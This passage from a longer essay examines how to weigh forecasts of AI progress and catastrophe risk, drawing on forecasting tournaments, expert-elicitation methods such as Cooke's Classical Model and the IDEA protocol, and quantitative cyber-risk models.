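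The same market question quotes a June 2025 newspaper article that called Google DeepMind's solution "imminent". Nobody can score that prediction, because "imminent" could mean next week or next year. Altman's forecast has a deadline but no agreed definition of AGI, so people may still disagree in 2029 about whether it came true. The guesses Martin Ford collected in 2018 have dates but no definition, and the earliest, 2029, isn't due yet either.

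Brundage, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, had similar trouble scoring his own predictions. He found his 2017 forecasts much easier to check than his 2016 ones because he had put most of them in a single blog post. But one predicted "impressive" progress, and he had forgotten to specify how to evaluate some of his forecasts about Atari games. He asked specialists to help him judge the results. If a careful forecaster struggles to score his own statements a year or two later, outsiders will have even more trouble scoring an executive's remarks from a podcast.

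People also remember correct forecasts better than wrong ones. Suppose 30 well-known people each predict when AI will reach some milestone, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being right by luck. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. That person may then seem to have unusual foresight, and few people will count the other 29. Hassabis's remark attracts attention now because somebody did solve Navier–Stokes. If the problem were still open, his forecast would be one of many that failed without much notice.

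AI Digest avoided this problem by collecting forecasts in advance and scoring all of them. Three staff of the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting very fast progress, appear by name in its results. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose high scores gave later participants an advantage.

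These are good results, and better evidence of forecasting skill than a remembered interview. But they cover only one year and only staff who agreed to be named, and all three overestimated progress on at least one benchmark. No comparable record exists for the heads of the leading companies. One nearly correct forecast and two that haven't resolved are far too few to show whether their position helps them forecast better or leads them to exaggerate.

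### Short-range accuracy and the risk by 2100

If the forecasters who were most accurate on short-range questions agreed about the risk in 2100, that would be a reason to favour their estimate. FRI looked for this pattern by dividing XPT participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions. The correlation between accuracy and each long-term risk estimate FRI examined was close to zero and not statistically significant, so the tournament doesn't support a claim that better forecasters are either more or less worried about long-term risk.

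The finding doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. Luck has a large effect on anyone's score over a few dozen questions, and it weakens any correlation that exists:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.4, but skill accounted for only a tenth of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. With 169 participants, chance often produces correlations of that size, so FRI could easily have missed a real link. More resolved questions, especially about AI, would help.

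The AI Digest survey produced a similar result for timelines. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not significant. The AI Futures Project notes that because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030, the results would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The two groups' similar scores are a good reason to resist that inference, since people can agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree about how much those benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away but does not expect benchmark progress to be slow.

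Forecasters can also underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating the risk by much. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If they became certain that powerful AI would arrive, and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise only to 0.13%. No resolved question has tested their predictions about what happens after such AI exists.

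The speed of progress could matter more. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and, for simplicity, treats these as the only two scenarios would raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8% if they raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. That is a reasonable response to several years of surprises, but the surprises are evidence only about which scenario is coming. The 2% and 10% estimates remain untested.

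The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have badly misjudged AI's abilities again, but they could still put the risk of extinction below 1% without contradicting themselves.

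## How much weight to give each source

Before seeing the XPT's results, Luisa Rodriguez expected to side with the superforecasters. When their estimates turned out lower than the experts', and on some risks lower than Rodriguez's own, Rodriguez began to find the experts more trustworthy. In the conversation with Ezra Karger that Rodriguez and Harris published, Rodriguez admitted to being suspicious of this reaction. The suspicion was fair, because people who choose whom to trust after seeing the numbers can usually find a reason to trust whoever agrees with them. It is better to settle the reasons for trusting a source before seeing its estimates.

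### Superforecasters, builders or surveys

The case for superforecasters rests on their record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) would prefer that governments not use any estimate of the probability of extinction, but if forced to choose, they would take superforecasters' estimates over AI experts'. They cite research in which domain experts forecast worse than generalists trained to combine varied information and limit their own biases.

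Superforecasters earned that record mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Karger's best argument for favoring the experts is that when a technology changes very fast, only people working at its frontier may understand what is happening. The XPT's first results give this some support, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, though not overall. The superforecasters' record is a weak reason to prefer their 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 to the experts' 3%, even though it is a good reason to listen to them about next year's events.

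The American Affairs reviewer argues for listening to the people closest to the technology because few institutions outside the AI companies have the expertise to judge it, and officials tend to compare AI with social media or crypto. Ignoring grand promises usually works, because about 90% of start-ups fail, but it is a serious mistake in the rare case where the promise is true. The reviewer asks readers to take seriously that the builders regard extreme outcomes as possible, without asking them to accept any particular date.

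That modest version is persuasive. Full deference to builders is harder to defend, because people equally close to the technology disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are a dead end. Builders also have no special knowledge of many of the things that determine whether powerful AI causes a catastrophe, such as how governments would respond to an early accident.

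Taking the midpoint between the groups' estimates isn't a safe compromise because, as Karger warns, the true risk may lie outside the range of their answers. Both groups' estimates could be far too high if people can't tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, or too low if both groups have missed something.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace makes a more limited claim for surveys. She argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future, since a government that rushes or restricts a technology is betting on the size of its benefits and harms. She thinks that, without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She calls the survey's figures rough estimates, and would usually rather people respond to them with a dedicated analysis than act on the exact numbers.

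A survey can at least show whether researchers are worried, so Narayanan and Kapoor are too harsh when they say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' combined numbers. But Grace's argument about unavoidable guesses doesn't show that thousands of quick answers are better than a few careful ones, and her preference for further analysis suggests she wouldn't claim this.

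### Keeping the probabilities out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on extinction forecasts, but not to making such forecasts as research. An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. AI catastrophe has no close precedent and no established theory, so a forecaster can only support a probability with a record of accuracy on other questions.

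Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record could reveal a tendency to overestimate tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F always knows and states the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a trillion events for Brier scores to show reliably that F is better.

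That number is enormous because, in this test, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and luck on the others hides the difference. A test of only rare events would be far more sensitive. If G gave 1% to each of 500 independent events and none of them happened, G's figure would almost certainly be too high, because if the chance really were 1%, at least one event would happen 99% of the time. Forecasting researchers can therefore test people on small probabilities, but they can't find 500 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about precedents is the stronger one.

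They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of a range. But they note in a footnote that the best answer under such a rule is the mean of the range. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% should say about 0.5%. On a log scale this is close to the top, but it is also the correct probability for a person with those beliefs, so it isn't a bias.

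Their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on any of this. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that officials must be able to explain the numbers they act on. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

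One reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and governments should also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk is high. The American Affairs reviewer describes a similar debate about "no regrets" policies, such as better cybersecurity and outside testing of AI models, which are worth having whether or not transformative AI arrives. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had long urged caution about regulating too early, began to wonder whether these would be nearly enough if AGI was only a few years away. A government that adopts only such policies is implicitly betting that the risk is low.

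Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure of 3% can't justify a costly law by itself. But a decision made without the figure still rests on a guess, and an unstated guess is harder to dispute. Karger compares risk forecasts to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s, which give everyone a stated number to argue with. He concedes that officials find it easier to rely on an analyst's account of how something could happen than on a number from a crowd of strangers. A sensible rule would be to publish the probability with its reasons and judge the law by those reasons.

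### How other fields weight experts

People who assess risks from volcanoes, nuclear plants and food-borne disease also have to combine expert opinions, and some choose the weights by testing the experts. In mathematician Roger Cooke's Classical Model, experts answer the real questions along with perhaps ten to fifteen test questions from their field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

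For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The expert's statistical accuracy, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. Informativeness, I, is higher when the expert's probabilities are more concentrated. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how the analysts multiply the two and give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a threshold. Each remaining expert's weight is

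wᵢ = (Cᵢ × Iᵢ) / (sum of C × I over the remaining experts)

Suppose Ana has an accuracy of 0.5 and an informativeness of 1, Ben has an accuracy of 0.4 and an informativeness of 2, and Carl has an accuracy of 0.001 and an informativeness of 4. Carl gives narrow ranges that usually miss the true value, so he falls below the accuracy threshold and is excluded. Multiplying accuracy by informativeness gives 0.5 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, so their weights are 38% and 62%.

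Early evidence for the method looked better than it was. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The researchers had scored the results on the same test questions they used to set the weights, which favored the performance weights. When Colson and Cooke later set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

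Cooke has an interest in the result, and earlier analyses by other researchers were mixed. One found that performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which chance could explain. Colson and Cooke reply that its way of holding back one question at a time was biased against performance weighting. The 42 wins in 49 studies are good evidence that the weights help, but the gain in accuracy is modest. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole distributions equally did. These ratios imply that averaging whole distributions equally gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting did.

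Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were and combining their full distributions, neither of which needs test questions. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to 200.

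The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives discussion a larger role. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain that each expert first works alone. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, and a best estimate, in that order, and then says how likely the range is to contain the true value. Asking for the extremes first keeps people from anchoring on their best guess. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these, usually with equal weights.

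The two methods can be combined. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied Cooke's weights to IDEA estimates from 58 people on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Performance weighting gave narrower ranges than equal weighting, with about the same statistical accuracy. They call the improvement modest and warn that other studies may find none. They also tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so the real gain may be smaller.

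### Test questions for a catastrophe

A good test question draws on the same knowledge as the real one, is neither easy to guess nor impossible to answer, and has an answer that will soon be known. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find enough such questions even for the Great Barrier Reef, which scientists monitor closely. Scores based on only a few questions also depend heavily on luck. On their 13 questions, one more true value outside an expert's range could cut the statistical accuracy score from 0.93 to 0.53. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

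Most of the available forecasting questions have little bearing on AI catastrophe. Questions about next year's benchmark scores are easy to write, but in the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions had no clear connection with beliefs about long-term risk. Questions about whether a company would shut down a misbehaving system, or how quickly regulators would react, are more relevant, but such events are rare and people may disagree about what happened.

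*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes clusters of early warning signs, each closely linked to the long-run outcome but only weakly to the others. This would spread the evidence across different mechanisms, but experts would still have to rely on hunches to choose the signs. Until someone finds better tests, performance weights make sense for near-term AI forecasts, but nobody has grounds for calculating them for the risk in 2100.

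### How many independent opinions?

Averaging works because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. If people read the same essays, work in the same few companies or talk to the same colleagues, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two people in a group of n, and suppose that their individual errors are about equally large. The average of their estimates is then only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

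effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty podcast guests whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent people. A survey of 2,778 researchers with r = 0.1 counts as about 10. These values of r are illustrative, because nobody can measure the correlation of errors about 2100 without knowing the right answers.

As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.5, going from ten guests to twenty raises it only from 1.8 to 1.9. Adding one person whose errors are independent of the group's would raise it to 2.8, provided the analyst gave that person about 35% of the weight instead of an equal one-eleventh share. An interviewer who already has ten guests from the leading companies would therefore learn more from one well-informed outsider than from ten more insiders.

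Publishing estimates can also make later ones less independent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament will know the XPT's medians and may stay close to them if they are rewarded for predicting one another's answers. The answers could then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

The calculation applies only when a survey is used as evidence about the future. If the question is what researchers believe, their shared mistakes don't matter, because a researcher who is wrong about AI still reports their own opinion accurately. ESPAI's 2,778 respondents then count as 2,778 separate data points, and the main worry is non-response.

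### Matching the source to the question

| Question | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening inside AI companies, and what could speed up or slow progress? | Interviews with builders | Whether people at different companies independently describe the same thing |
| How widely do opinions in the field vary? | A survey of a defined population | The response rate and the full spread of answers |
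| What will a measurable quantity be next year? | The current trend and the median of a tournament | Whether the starting figure is up to date |
| Why do informed people disagree? | An adversarial collaboration | Whether each side can state the other's case |
| How likely is a catastrophe by 2100? | Estimates from several groups, side by side | Whether the decision depends on which group is right |

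One good witness can be enough to establish that something happens. An engineer who waits a week for computing power knows that there is a queue, and nineteen more interviews would mostly show how common such queues are.

Near-term forecasts are the easiest to check, but the events that are easiest to define often matter least. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are both sceptics, cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters gave a 96% chance, and the two agreed with them, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought such a weak definition had little bearing on policy.

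For catastrophic risks, Karger suggests testing a decision against each group's estimate. If a law would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, the cut would be 0.038 percentage points on the superforecasters' estimate and 0.3 points on the AI experts'. A government that considers a cut of 0.01 points enough to justify the law should pass it on either estimate. If it would require a cut of 0.1 points, the decision depends on which group it believes, and it should admit that the case is uncertain.

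The tenth is a guess too. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which an overall probability of doom doesn't show. One can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, but it is hard to say what "nobody acts" means for AI, since companies work on making their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. Estimates of the risk with and without a specific policy would be more useful than another estimate of the total risk.

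### Designs that combine methods

Field and colleagues combined open conversation with a survey's fixed definitions. Twenty of their 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were divided on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI developer crossed them. Ten of the 25 came through referrals and professional contacts, so their views may overlap, although the team asked for referrals to people who might disagree.

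A study like this could also ask each participant for a private probability estimate before and after the interview, using a definition everyone has seen. Researchers could then measure how far the conversation had changed people's estimates and use the transcripts to see why. Recruiting from a random list, as Vael Gates did, would make the estimates more representative.

Quantitative risk models go further by dividing a disaster into parts that different experts can judge. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) studies one step in a cyberattack. The researchers showed security specialists the hardest task from the Cybench hacking test that a hypothetical model could solve. The specialists then used the IDEA protocol to estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating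 this with harder tasks links an observable test score to a probability of real harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack. In outline, each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

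Expected damage is the product of the four factors, so if AI raised each one by 50%, expected damage would rise about fivefold. Experts who overestimated every factor by 50% would likewise overestimate expected damage about fivefold.

Nine security experts estimated the factors for one of the attacks in two rounds, with a discussion in between. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they didn't have to reach consensus or change their first answers. Their estimates varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and their estimates of AI's effect varied more as the test tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models.

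Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, which let them fill in all nine attack models cheaply. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage. That result depends heavily on the simulated experts, because human experts had completed the full process for only one attack. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and they predicted a lower total risk.

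The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the people, but that isn't evidence that they were more accurate. Simulated experts that run on the same model may share most of their errors, so fifty of them could provide little more evidence than one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which develops a way to evaluate panels of simulated experts, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's and leaned positive.

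Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other specialists could identify which estimate they dispute. For example, someone who thinks the model overstates the danger can argue that it includes too many attackers, and police or security companies may have records that help settle the point.
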